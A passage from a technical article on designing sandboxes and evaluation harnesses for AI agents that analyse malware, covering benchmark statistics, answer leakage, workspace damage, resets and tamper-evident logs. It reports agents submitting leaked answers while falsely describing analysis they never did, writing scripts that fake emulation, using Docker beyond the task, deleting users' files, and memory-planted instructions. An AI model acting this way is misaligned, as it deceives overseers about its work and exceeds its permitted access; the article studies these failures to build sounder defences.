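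Deadlines can have a similar effect. Each CrackMeBench run lasts at most five minutes, including the time the model takes to respond. All the failures in the published results are timeouts in which the agent never submitted an answer. Claude Opus 4.7 solved one main puzzle with 42 seconds left after 11 calls to the model, so it would have timed out if each call had taken four seconds longer. GPT-5.5's slowest success would have timed out with two more seconds per call. Anthropic has noticed that success rates vary with the time of day, probably because providers respond more slowly when they are busy, but it hasn't measured the effect.

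Most of the failed runs would probably still have failed with a longer time limit. Benkraouda and colleagues found that 85% of successful runs ended within five minutes. With a larger budget, Claude Opus 4.7 solved about 14% of 28 challenges where it had previously run out, and GPT-5 solved about 10% of 29. A harness can avoid the problem of slow providers by limiting model calls or the amount of text instead of time, but it should still keep a generous time limit for runs that hang.

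The rule for stopping also has to be the same for every run. In the Elastic Security Labs test, another Claude model supervised the runs and could extend one that seemed promising or kill one that seemed stuck. It stopped work on one heavily protected program after about $2, while another program took $6 to solve. Killing runs this way saves money in practical work, but some of the recorded failures may be runs that the supervisor stopped too early.

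### What a score of 11 out of 12 can establish

GPT-5.5 solved 11 of the 12 main puzzles, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7, and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved 5. All three had the same image, prompt template, tools and time limit, which makes the comparison fair. It is still imprecise, because there were only 12 puzzles and each model attempted each one only once.

A confidence interval gives a range of success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. The simplest formula works badly for small samples. For 11 out of 12, it gives a range from 76% to 107%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this:

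(p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For GPT-5.5, p is 11/12, or 0.917, and n is 12. The interval is centred on 0.816, with a margin of 0.170 on either side.

| Model | Solved | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11 of 12 | 65% to 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 of 12 | 32% to 81% |
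| Kimi K2 | 5 of 12 | 19% to 68% |

The calculation treats the twelve puzzles as a random sample of similar puzzles. This assumption is generous, since the developers deliberately wrote six easier and six harder ones. The intervals also apply only to puzzles of this kind, so they can't be extended to malware.

The intervals for GPT-5.5 and Claude overlap, but this doesn't prove that the models are equally good. All the models attempted the same puzzles, so a paired comparison can control for puzzle difficulty. It counts only the puzzles that one model solved and the other failed.

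GPT-5.5 solved every puzzle that Claude solved, plus four more. If the models were equally good, each of those four puzzles would be as likely to favour one as the other, and all four would favour the same model 12.5% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁴). The result is therefore suggestive but weak evidence of a difference. GPT-5.5 leads Kimi by six puzzles to none, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. Claude leads Kimi by two to none, which would happen by chance half the time. Making three comparisons increases the risk that at least one will mislead by chance, so even the 3% result needs some caution.

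It takes at least six differences, all in the same direction, to reach significance at the usual 5% level. GPT-5.5 and Claude differed on a third of the puzzles, so about 18 puzzles might have been enough if the pattern had continued. The templates make it easy to generate more puzzles, but a new seed only changes the details of an old puzzle, so new templates would provide better evidence.

Running each task several times shows how consistent the agent is. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, resets the software to an identical state before each run. Even so, three runs by the same model on one task scored between 0 and 0.679. A reader who saw only one of those runs might have concluded that the model was hopeless at the task or that it was fairly good.

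In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much agents' scores vary between repeated runs. They tested twelve combinations of model, agent program and settings, using three models in all, and ran each combination ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 runs in total. The gap between a combination's highest and lowest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so an apparent improvement of 2 or 3 points from one run could be noise.

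However, more runs can't replace more tasks. Suppose an agent solves six of twelve tasks 90% of the time and the other six 30% of the time, for an average of 60%. An estimate of its success rate on tasks of this kind in general would have a typical error of about 14 percentage points with one run per task and about 9 points with ten. Even unlimited runs would leave an error of almost 9 points, because the result would still depend on which twelve tasks were chosen. It would be a mistake to treat 120 runs on twelve tasks as 120 different tasks in the Wilson formula. To compare two models, the analyst can calculate the difference in success rates for each task and then average those differences.

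Repeated runs also allow researchers to calculate pass@k, as in the SRE-Bench results, and pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. For one of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, a single attempt succeeded 34.4% of the time. At least one of five attempts succeeded on 52.9% of tasks, but all five succeeded on only 15.5%. For malware analysis, pass^k is usually more relevant, since there is rarely an oracle to pick out the correct attempt. CrackMeBench uses pass@3 differently, for up to three submissions within one run, so its figures can't be compared directly with these.

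### Answers that leak into a run

Repeated runs are useful only if none of them benefits from the others. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes how Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading earlier attempts in the Git history, a record of saved changes that nobody had cleared between runs. Leftover files can also lower scores. If they fill the disk and ten runs crash, one problem is recorded as ten failures.

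In 2026, Quarkslab ran into several kinds of leakage while testing a customer's claim that language models made obfuscation, the deliberate scrambling of program code, pointless. The researchers hid text in small programs, protected the programs with increasing amounts of obfuscation and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to recover the text. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 in most sessions and Opus 5 in later ones. It had up to 80 minutes and also had to write a script that could extract the text automatically. The programs were for ARM processors but the computer had an Intel-type processor, so the agent needed an emulator to run them.

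In one session, the workspace still contained the list of hidden texts that the researchers had used to build the program. The agent found the list and used it to submit the right answers. It then described in detail how it had emulated the program's decryption, which it had never done. Anyone who checked only whether the answers were correct would have believed the report.

In another experiment, the agent had to work out how an Android app proved its identity to a server, but the proof depended on information that only the server had. The agent recorded genuine messages and sent them again, but the server rejected them because they had expired. While investigating, the agent noticed a Docker container running on its own machine and used Docker to read a file inside it, instead of continuing to analyse the app. Resetting the agent's workspace before the run wouldn't have helped, because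 that container would still have been there. The agent's commands should have had no access to the Docker engine.

The required scripts were also misleading. Several began with a description of an emulation that used Unicorn, but the code never loaded Unicorn and just printed the answer. In one such case, the transcript shows that the agent had analysed the program by copying five tables of numbers from it, rewriting the decoding formula in Python and realising that one of the inputs made no difference to the result. When the researchers asked for a script that did emulate the program, the agent couldn't get one to work. In other cases the agent did no real analysis of the program. One script had a fallback function that returned a "verified known result". Sometimes the answer came from an earlier session with a similar program that happened to contain the same text.

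Some honest runs went wrong because of hints in the starting files. One file name contained "sh2", the researchers' abbreviation for the second version of their string hider. The agent thought this meant the SH-2, a 1990s Hitachi processor, and spent time looking for code written for it. When programs checked whether they were being debugged, the agent repeatedly described this harmless protection as spyware or as malware that contacts a control server, and sometimes invented evidence.

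Quarkslab's experiments show that these failures happen with capable models, but it calls the work exploratory and doesn't report how often each problem occurred. Some sessions produced honest scripts based on real work.

Several precautions would have prevented most of the leaks. The harness can create a new workspace for every run and copy in only the files on a short list, which is safer than trying to delete everything that shouldn't be there. The harness can also search the workspace for the known answer before the agent starts, though this won't find an encoded answer. The agent program's memory and session history may be stored outside the workspace, so they need the same treatment. If every run of a test has a different answer, one carried over from an earlier session will be wrong. Testing a script on a second version of the program being analysed, with different hidden text, would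 expose a script that only prints the old answer.

CAISI likewise recommends removing files and Git histories that reveal solutions. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, replaces each project's history with a single entry before the agent starts and restores the original only for scoring. When it reran two programming benchmarks this way, with restricted network access, it found a growing gap between the new scores and the standard ones.

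Malware collections often label files with the name of the malware family, and a folder may contain an earlier analyst's notes or an antivirus report, any of which could give away the answer. For a test, the harness should give the file a neutral name and leave out the notes and reports. In ordinary casework, earlier notes can save hours, and the harness should hide them only if the aim is a second opinion. These steps don't remove what a model learned in training, a problem SRE-Bench addresses by keeping its programs private.

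### What stays variable

Even with identical files and limits, a model rarely produces the same output twice. It normally chooses each piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Output still varies at temperature zero, where the model should always choose the most likely option, because the provider's hardware processes many requests together and tiny rounding differences can change which option ranks first. Bjarnason and colleagues found about as much variation at temperature zero as at normal settings. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and a different early command then led to different results and a different plan. Temperature zero also cut one model's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%, so using it for repeatability can mean testing a weaker agent.

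Costs also vary between runs on the same program. Elastic Security Labs gave Claude the same unprotected program twice as a control, and the runs cost $0.43 and $0.36. A difference of about 10% between single runs on two other programs would therefore mean very little.

The provider can also change or withdraw a hosted model. David and Gervais log each model's exact identifier but warn that repeating their runs still depends on the provider. A laboratory comparing a new model with an old one should run both in the same period and alternate between them, so that slow service affects both. If the old model is no longer available, its old scores are only a rough guide. A laboratory that downloads a model and runs it itself can store and hash it, so the provider can't withdraw it, but different hardware may still produce different text.

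Control servers that have gone offline are harder to handle, because resetting the sandbox won't bring them back. If someone recorded the traffic while a server was running, a simulated server can give later runs the same replies. Replaying a recording often fails when the connection is encrypted, because the two sides agree on new keys each time. The simulated server then has to take part in the key exchange, and the sample has to accept it. The harness should save each new file or reply that a sample receives, along with its hash and the date.

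## How an agent can damage its own analysis inside an intact container

Sandboxes that start out identical stay that way only until the agent's first command. The agent then saves notes, unpacks files and perhaps runs the sample, and each step changes the environment that later steps depend on. Isolation doesn't prevent this, because it restricts only what crosses the sandbox's boundary. The agent's notes, scripts, tools and working copy of the sample are all inside with the malware.

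By default, the REMnux server keeps samples and the agent's output in neighbouring folders inside the same user's home folder. If the agent runs a sample under that account, the sample can normally write to both folders. It could therefore alter the agent's output and make the report false, even if the sandbox passes every isolation test.

### What goes wrong and how to notice it

| Damage | How it arises | Visible or silent | What reveals it |
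|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted or deleted work folder | The agent runs a sample that can write where the agent writes | Visible, unless only a few files change | Missing or renamed files, contents that don't match a saved hash |
| Altered tool or library | The sample changes it, or the agent installs another version | Silent | A changed hash, a wrong result on a file with a known answer |
| Patched sample | The agent edits or unpacks its only copy in place | Silent | A SHA-256 hash that differs from the one recorded at the start |
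| Dead shell | The agent kills too many processes, or the sample kills the shell | Visible, but the cause is unclear | The exit code, a gap in the harness's log |
| Full disk | The sample or a tool writes very large files | Partly silent | Empty or cut-off files, no free space |
| Leftovers from an earlier detonation | Two samples run in the same environment | Silent | A process older than the detonation, a result that a clean copy does not repeat |
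| Wrong name in a decompiler database | The agent saves a guess as a function's name | Silent | A fresh reading of the original code that disagrees |

Agents often have good reasons to change a sample. Malware may quit when it detects a debugger, and analysts commonly get past the check by editing a few bytes so that it always passes. Unpacking can also change the file, because the compression program UPX overwrites the original unless the user names a separate output file. If the agent calculates the hash for its report after either step, defenders will search for a file that exists only in the sandbox. An agent that has removed the debugger check may also report that the sample has none.

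A tool can give wrong results without any sabotage. Some malware consists of Python programs packed into a single executable, and unpacking one can fill the work folder with the sample's own copies of common Python modules. Python looks for most modules first in the folder of the script it is running. A script that the agent saves in the work folder may therefore load the sample's copy of a module instead of the installed one, and so run the sample's code when the agent intended only static analysis. The installed module never changes, so a read-only root file system doesn't prevent this and checking the hashes of the installed tools wouldn't detect it, but running the script from an otherwise empty folder would give a different result.

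Where a hash check is useful, the harness should run it from outside the container, because a tampered hashing program inside could print the expected value.

If an agent detonates two samples in the same virtual machine without resetting it in between, what the first leaves behind can be mistaken for the second's behaviour or can keep the second from running fully. Suppose the first sample installs a service that contacts its control server every ten minutes. The recorder logs that contact while the second sample is running, and the agent attributes it to the second sample. Malware also often leaves a marker on an infected machine to avoid infecting it twice. If both samples belong to the same family, the second may find the marker and exit, and the agent may classify it as harmless.

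Even visible damage can be hard to interpret. An agent trying to stop a frozen sample may kill every process with a certain name, including the one running its own shell or tool server. The model then receives only a message that the tool stopped, which looks like a temporary fault, so it may repeat the command that killed the tool. When the disk fills up, some tools report an error, while others save an incomplete file and appear to finish normally.

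Such failures are hard to count from logs. *AOS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can manage changing workloads, found log text about a full disk in 56 of 390 trials and about running out of processes or open files in 47. It derives no failure rate from these matches, because agents often speculate in their messages about why something went wrong. The harness should therefore measure free space and record exit codes itself.

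Agents also misread logs. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave agents machine-learning research tasks lasting up to 24 hours. In one run, the agent spent more than 55 messages monitoring a stalled training job, although the log kept repeating the same line. In another, the agent took empty logs as a sign of failure and cancelled three jobs after 52 minutes. Both runs used GPT-5, and newer models may do better. In a malware sandbox, an agent could similarly use up all its time waiting for an unpacker that had stopped working.

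### How a guess spreads through a decompiler database

Compiled malware usually lacks its original function names, so the decompiler generates labels such as FUN_00401a20. Agents replace these with descriptive names and save them in the decompiler's database, which makes the code much easier to read later. But the name alone doesn't show whether the agent had strong evidence for it or was guessing.

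*Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent* (2026) describes a system in which a model names and briefly summarises each function, starting with those that call no others. It then moves up to the functions that call them, reading code that already contains the new names, along with the summaries. In a later step, the model reads each renamed function and its summary, and suggests which techniques from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, the function might use. This order is sensible because a function is hard to understand before the functions it calls, but it also means that an early mistake can carry through to the final report.

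Suppose the agent finds a routine that encrypts a block of data and names it `encrypt_file`, although the malware uses it only to hide its own settings. Another function calls the routine once for each setting in a list. Because of the wrong name, this function seems to encrypt many files, so the agent names it `encrypt_all_files`. The main function calls `encrypt_all_files`, so the agent reports that the malware is ransomware.

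After the agent's first wrong name, each later name follows reasonably from the code as the agent sees it. Rereading the main function won't expose the mistake, because the wrong names are now part of the text. Importing the original file into a new database removes them, so a second analysis can reach a different conclusion.

### Ransomware in the notes folder

This example is invented, but it requires nothing unusual of the sample or the agent. An agent receives a Linux program that may be ransomware. The agent works in a container with no network access, inside a virtual machine. The harness mounts the original sample read-only and gives the agent one writable folder.

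The agent copies the sample into this folder and spends half an hour on static analysis. By then the folder also contains a Ghidra database with 60 renamed functions, a script that decodes hidden text and a file of notes. In the notes, the agent has listed two server addresses and a function that "probably" creates the encryption key. It has also written that it has found no code for deleting backups.

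To see which files the program attacks, the agent runs it in the work folder. Within seconds, the program encrypts and renames every file there and leaves a ransom note. It also tries to encrypt the original sample, but the kernel blocks the write because that mount is read-only. Nothing has reached the host, and the installed tools survive because the container's root file system is read-only too.

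The notes, the script and the database are lost. The harness's log still has every command and every result the model received, so an analyst could reconstruct part of the work. But the log doesn't include output that tools saved straight to disk and that the agent never displayed.

The detonation also produced poor evidence about the sample. The agent wanted to know which files the ransomware attacks, but nearly all the files within reach were the agent's own. If it reports that the ransomware targets text notes and Ghidra databases, that finding reflects the folder's contents rather than the malware's design.

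The agent now finds its notes unreadable and rewrites them from what remains in its context. It gets the two server addresses right. It drops "probably" from the description of the key function because the program did encrypt files, although the detonation didn't show which function created the key. It no longer has the remark about backups, so it assumes the program does what ransomware usually does and writes that it deletes backups. When the agent prepares its report, it reads the new notes and presents all of this as observation.

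The new file looks just like the old one, so a reader of the report would have no reason to doubt it. But a reviewer could notice that the notes are newer than the detonation and that nothing in the harness's log supports the claim about backups.

### Evidence that agents rewrite their own records

Agents can lose track of their evidence even without ransomware. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so many agent programs replace the older part of a long run with a summary, a step called compaction. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) examined 667 such summaries from runs in which an agent did everyday tasks in simulated apps. They checked whether each entry had a source in the apps' output or the previous summary.

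| Type of entry | Entries | Share without a source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open tasks | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |

Min and Chen treat these shares as upper limits because the separate model that checked the entries tended to reject too many. In 29 of the 35 failed runs they analysed, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific entry in a summary. No output from the apps supported 22 of those entries, and three more contradicted the output.

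If the same pattern holds for malware, rebuilt notes would contain mostly correct hashes and addresses but much less reliable conclusions. A quick review could miss the faulty conclusions, because hashes and addresses are the easiest to check. Rebuilt notes could also be worse than these summaries, because the program that writes a summary still has the history it is summarising, while an agent that has lost its notes may have only fragments.

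An agent can lose even a finding it has confirmed. In an example from *Slipstream* (2026), a summary replaced a confirmed name with an invented one. The agent then searched for the wrong thing and never recovered, and no error message appeared.

*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes a case that resembles an interrupted detonation. Claude Code was running a script that sent a series of queries to an online service. Two results appeared on the screen before a time limit killed the script. The session summary recorded both queries as completed, and Claude Code accepted this in a later session, but the output file contained no successful results. This is one incident from one user's work, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

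The paper recommends treating results as unconfirmed if the command that produced them ended with a non-zero exit code, the usual sign that a program failed. This rule needs adjusting for malware analysis because many tools return a non-zero code when they find something. The harness must be configured with the meaning of each tool's codes. The script in this case ended with code 143, which normally means that another process sent it a signal to stop, so the harness could safely have treated that code as a warning.

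In their sandbox for agent skills, Truong-Le and colleagues don't treat the agent's statement that it refused or skipped a command as evidence that it did so. Checking the rebuilt notes against a system-call record would expose the false claim about backups, because the record would contain no attempt to delete a backup.

### Why tighter isolation does not help

Removing more permissions from the container or strengthening the virtual machine around it would not have saved the notes in the ransomware example. The ransomware needed only permission to change files in the work folder, which the agent also needs to do its job. When both run under the same account, the kernel's ordinary file permissions don't distinguish between them.

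Some limits that protect the host can also disrupt the agent's work. The agent's shell and the sample share one cap on processes, so once the sample has used it up, the agent can't start the command that would stop the sample. Similarly, if the sample and the decompiler together exceed the memory limit, the kernel may kill the decompiler. Lowering either limit makes these failures more likely.

Making everything read-only to protect the notes would also prevent the agent from taking any. The agent would have to keep all its findings in the model's context, where compaction would eventually rewrite them. Its tools need to write files too. Ghidra has to save its database, an unpacker needs somewhere to put the files it extracts, and many other tools create temporary files.

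Read-only mounts suit files that no legitimate step should change, such as the original sample and the installed tools. CrackMeBench separates its folders this way. Read-only mounts can't protect notes that the agent has to keep updating, or stop it from saving a wrong name in a database.

A boundary between the agent and the sample would have protected the notes. The agent could run the sample under a second account that has no access to the work folder, although this fails if the sample gains root. A separate detonation machine is safer, because the sample never shares a file system with the notes.

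### Documented cases

The documented cases of agents destroying their own files or processes come from benchmarks and ordinary software work. None involves live malware, but similar accidents could happen in a malware sandbox.

Garikaparthi and colleagues report that in one ResearchGym run, the agent force-killed every Python process, including its own. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) describes tests of models on office tasks such as managing files and querying databases. During the tests, a deletion removed the server that ran the agent, and Roig had to reinstall it. Roig suggests using containers, but they would protect the server only if it ran outside the container where the agent's commands run. In the simplest REMnux setup, the server shares a machine with the agent's tools, so the same accident could end the analysis.

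Several of the worst losses happened during cleanup. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told a Claude Code agent to work on copies and leave the original files alone. An old test folder contained 614 links to the originals. When the agent cleared the folder, the deletion followed the links and removed about 48,000 live files in less than two minutes. It also destroyed the stored copies that Git needed to restore them. The account is based on a Reddit post that its author has since deleted. In a sandbox, a link from the work folder to a writable shared folder would create the same danger, but mounting the shared folder read-only would block the deletion.

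Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude to write a script to safely remove other agents' temporary files. Claude tested whether the script would refuse to delete his home folder, and the script refused. But the test's own cleanup step used the same variable name for the files to delete, and it wiped the home folder. Guillemot recovered most of his data from sources including Git and the logs of his agent sessions. In a malware sandbox, a log that the harness keeps outside the container could also help recover lost work.

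Backups don't help if the agent can destroy them together with the originals. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that a Cursor agent at the software company PocketOS took nine seconds to delete a storage volume containing the company's live database. The latest backups were on the same volume, and the newest surviving backup was three months old. Similarly, if an agent kept a second copy of its notes in its work folder, ransomware would encrypt both copies.

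These cases became known because somebody noticed that files or processes were missing. An altered library or a wrong function name leaves nothing obviously missing, so the lack of published cases of such damage is only weak evidence that it is rare.

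## Discarding damaged state without losing the evidence

To repair a workspace that it suspects is damaged, an agent would first have to find every change, possibly with tools that the sample has altered. Replacing the whole environment with a clean copy avoids that search. However, replacement only removes damage from the disposable part of the sandbox, and it also destroys any evidence that the harness hasn't already saved.

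### How a container and a virtual machine become clean again

A container keeps its changes in its own writable layer. According to Docker's *Storage drivers*, removing the container deletes that layer and leaves the image unchanged. Fresh installations of Docker Engine 29 and later use a different component to manage layers, but removing a container has the same effect.

Stopping a container does not remove the damage, because the container keeps its writable layer and a tool that the sample altered is still altered after a restart. Docker's *Storage* warns that temporary folders held in memory do lose their contents when the container stops. A builder who restarts a frozen container could therefore lose the agent's temporary files and keep the damaged decompiler.

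A virtual machine returns to a snapshot, a saved copy of its disk and sometimes its memory. CAPE's *Saving the Virtual Machine* tells operators to take the snapshot while Windows is fully booted and CAPE's helper program is running, so each analysis resumes from a working desktop. On XenServer, one of the systems CAPE supports, the operator can instead make the disk reset at every boot. This is slower because Windows has to start each time, but it still prevents malware from permanently changing the disk. Physical machines need re-imaging software such as Fog or Clonezilla, which CAPE's *Saving the Guest* describes.

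The builder should take the snapshot before any sample is copied to the machine. A snapshot taken after cleaning up an infection may preserve whatever the cleanup missed, and every later run would then start with it.

### What survives a reset

The `--rm` option removes a container as soon as it stops, but not everything the container wrote. In an example in Docker's *Running containers*, a container started with `--rm` writes to a named volume, a storage area that Docker manages outside the container, and the data is still there afterwards. Files written to host mounts also survive. If the decompiler's cache or the analysis database is on a volume, a new container starts from a clean image but still has the old contamination. Malware can satisfy the persistence term in Avina and colleagues' risk formula this way.

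Changes to remote services also survive a rollback. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report about the corrections. Rolling back the sandbox deletes the report but leaves the database changed. In a malware laboratory, an agent might enter the wrong family name in a shared database before its container is reset. The next agent would read that name as an established fact.

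Tools that agents define for one another can carry contamination without any obvious sign. In an example from *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026), an agent calls a shared tool expecting dates in American format but gets another format because of something an earlier agent did, and the log shows only a successful call. A shared script for decoding malware text could cause the same problem if one agent adjusted it for one sample and the next agent used it on another.

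Saved notes can preserve an attack as well as a mistake. *Zombie Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory, and found that shortening, summarising or ranking the memories did not reliably remove the instructions. Summarising can also make an instruction look more trustworthy. For example, an agent might note that "text in the sample says to ignore its network traffic", and a later summary might shorten this to "ignore network traffic for this family", which keeps the instruction but omits that it came from the sample. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this provenance laundering, and proposes that the platform, rather than the model, store each note's source, trust level and history of rewriting.

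The model's context is outside the container, so resetting the container doesn't change it. After a reset, the model may try to open files or run tools that the reset removed. Guo and colleagues point out that keeping the old history can mislead the agent, while deleting it loses the record of what failed. Their system keeps the history and adds a message recording the rollback, the contents of the restored state and how earlier attempts from that point ended.

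That approach suits an accident such as a crashed tool or a full disk. If text in the sample misled the model, keeping the history also keeps the misleading text. In that case, the harness should start a new session and give it only facts that someone has checked against the original tool output.

### Choosing when to reset

Resetting more often reduces the risk of contamination but takes more time and discards more work. In the table, a task is the complete analysis of one sample.

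| Reset after every | Time cost | Work lost | Contamination that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | A delay at every step | Anything the harness hasn't copied out, including files the next command needs | Only what survives outside the sandbox |
| Detonation | A delay at each detonation | Only the contents of the detonation environment | The agent's own mistakes in its notes and databases |
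| Task | One delay per sample | None before the report, unless an accident ruins the task | Effects of one detonation on the next |
| Batch | One delay for many samples | None before the batch ends, unless an accident ruins it | Effects of one sample on another sample's report |

Resetting after every command rarely makes sense, because analysis usually takes several connected steps. A decompiler can't open an unpacked file if a reset has just deleted it. Resets also take time. At 15 seconds each, resets after the 27 tool calls in the analysis of the fake Chrome installer would have added almost seven minutes to a ten-minute job.

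Copying files may account for little of the delay in a reset. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured a simple reset for coding agents that copied the files back, restarted the agent and repeated its earlier actions. The reset took 14.2 seconds, and copying took only 4% of that time. Restoring a snapshot of a running machine is much faster. The same paper reports 120 to 700 milliseconds for a Firecracker microVM, compared with 1 to 10 seconds for saving a Docker container as an image and restarting it.

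Detonations are a better point for a reset because they are much more likely than ordinary commands to cause damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analysis needs eight detonations and each has a 10% chance of damaging the workspace. If they all share one environment, the probability that it stays undamaged throughout is

0.9^8 ≈ 0.43

so about 43% of analyses finish without damage. In the rest, an accident can affect every later detonation. The average number of detonations that start in an undamaged workspace is

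1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^7 ≈ 5.7

which leaves 2.3 of the eight starting in a damaged one.

Starting a new container for each of the eight detonations adds 15 seconds each time, or two minutes in total. Accidents still average 0.8 per analysis, but every detonation now starts clean, so an accident spoils only the result of the detonation in which it happens. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021) ran each sample for five minutes, citing an earlier finding that malware tends to run little new code after the first two minutes. At five minutes each, eight detonations take 40 minutes, so the resets add 5%.

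Resetting only after every second detonation would save one of the two minutes. But the second detonation in each of the four pairs would have a 10% chance of starting in a damaged workspace, an average of 0.4 such detonations per analysis. Repeating them at five minutes each would take two minutes on average, twice the time saved, and the laboratory would repeat them only if someone noticed the damage.

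The calculation assumes that accidents are independent, which is doubtful when all eight detonations use the same sample. If the first detonation encrypts the work folder, the others probably will too. The 43% figure would then be too pessimistic for most samples, but separate containers would still matter for the destructive ones, because each detonation would start with intact files and the recordings would show which ones it attacked.

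### A lasting analysis container and a disposable detonation machine

The agent needs its notes and databases for hours, while a detonation environment shouldn't outlast a single run. Two separate environments can meet both needs. The first is an analysis container that lasts for the whole task and never executes the sample. It holds the tools, the decompiler database and a read-only copy of the sample. The second is a detonation machine, which for Windows malware is a virtual machine cloned from a clean snapshot. The agent has no command line on it and can only request a run:

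1. The agent names the sample by its hash and chooses a duration and a network setup from a fixed list.
2. The harness creates the detonation machine, copies in the sample and starts the recorders.
3. When the time is up, the harness pauses the machine, saves the evidence and destroys the machine.
4. The harness puts a read-only copy of the results in the analysis container.

CAPE already provides much of the second half, including a fresh virtual machine for each run and an optional full memory dump. An agent's harness could submit samples to CAPE and collect the results.

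Recorders outside the detonation machine are harder for the sample to tamper with. *An Orchestrated Sandbox for Side-Channel Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems Malware* (2025) describes a sandbox that captures network packets on the virtual cable between the guest and the host, but records system calls with a program inside the guest. Malware with administrator rights could stop the system-call recorder or falsify its output, but could not do the same to the packet capture. CAPE also monitors Windows functions from inside the guest.

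Some recording has to happen inside the machine, because a packet capture taken outside doesn't show which functions the malware called or what its traffic contained before encryption. The inside recorder should send its records off the machine continuously during the run instead of keeping them on disk until the end. If it stops sending records while the outside recorder still shows traffic, the agent should suspect tampering rather than report that the sample stopped acting.

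The analysis container still needs the isolation described earlier for static analysis, with the `noexec` option on the folders that hold samples and unpacked files. It also needs its own checkpoints.

### Evidence that the agent can add but not alter

In the earlier ransomware example, a separate detonation machine would have kept the sample away from the agent's notes, but the agent could still have overwritten them by mistake. The evidence store should therefore accept new entries and refuse changes to old ones.

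*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most ordinary agent programs keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. It recommends append-only storage that only the agent's runtime, here the harness, can write to. On Linux, `chattr +a` makes a file append-only, but root can undo this, so the file should be on the harness's side.

The agent would save a note by calling a tool, and the harness would add the time and the number of the command that the note is based on. The agent would correct a note by adding another that refers to it. The agent in the ransomware example would then have found its original "probably", and its remark that it had seen no code for deleting backups.

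A hash chain makes later changes detectable. The harness calculates a hash for each record from the record itself and the hash before it:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is record i, hᵢ is its hash and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Altering record 40 changes its hash and every hash after it. Someone who controls the whole log could still alter a record and recalculate the later hashes, or cut off the last few records, so the harness should copy the newest hash to a separate system at regular intervals. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends this kind of anchoring along with append-only storage, and cites a call from the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the US standards institute, for logs that agent systems cannot tamper with.

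The store needs a size limit for each run, since a confused agent could fill it with repeated notes. It also needs restricted access, because a complete log may contain a victim's data and all the hostile text that the model read. Append-only storage keeps false notes along with true ones, so each note should point to the raw output that supports it.

### One container for all agents, or one each

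When a system divides an analysis among several agents, the builder has to decide whether those agents share an environment. Two published designs differ on this, though neither analyses malware.

*Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (David and Gervais, 2025) describes MAPTA, a system that looks for security flaws in web applications. A coordinator plans the work, sandbox agents carry it out, and a validation agent attacks each suspected flaw to check whether it is real. Each sandbox agent has its own model context, but all the agents on a job share one Docker container. Sharing the container saves setup time and lets later steps reuse installed tools, downloaded files and login cookies. When the job ends, MAPTA removes the container and keeps only the evidence and minimal logs.

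The weakness is that the validation agent shares a container with the other agents, so it could confirm an attack that succeeds only because an earlier agent left a login cookie there. MAPTA solved 76.9% of 104 web security challenges, but that score doesn't show whether sharing is harmful, because MAPTA used only a single agent for those challenges.

In *SCARVA* (Barsch, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026), an analyst agent decides whether a known flaw in a software library endangers an application that uses it, and one or more judge agents check its claims. Each agent runs in its own container, and no state passes from one run to the next. The analyst has read-only access to the source code through a mount. The judges can read the analyst's output and a record of its tool calls but can't change either, and they have no access to the source code.

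Barsch and colleagues trust the record of tool calls but not the analyst's output, because the system collects the record independently. In two cases, the analyst claimed to have obtained a security advisory, but the judge found no sign in the record that it had retrieved one. The record may be less independent in runs with Claude Code, which writes its own tool calls to a file. Agents in SCARVA can become root inside their containers, so this record is trustworthy only if they cannot alter that file. Only an instruction in the judge's prompt forbids it from executing the analyst's files, so with live malware, the judge's mounts should block execution too.

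SCARVA deliberately carries some information forward. In a second round, the analyst starts with a new session and workspace but receives the judges' reports. Feedback from four judges raised the Qwen 3.8 model's balanced accuracy from 66.7% to 81.9%. (Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the endangered applications and the safe ones.) The feedback helped in 13 of 18 combinations of analyst and judge, and lowered accuracy by up to 3 points in the other five. Human reviewers found 85% of a sample of the judges' checks correct, so the reports can bring errors into a clean workspace.

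Neither study compares shared and separate containers on the same task, so the choice has to depend on what each agent does. Agents doing static analysis of the same sample can reasonably share the persistent container, because reloading a large program into a decompiler takes time. An agent that checks their work should have its own container with read-only access to theirs. Otherwise an altered library could mislead both the checker and the agents it checks, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

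### What to save before destroying anything

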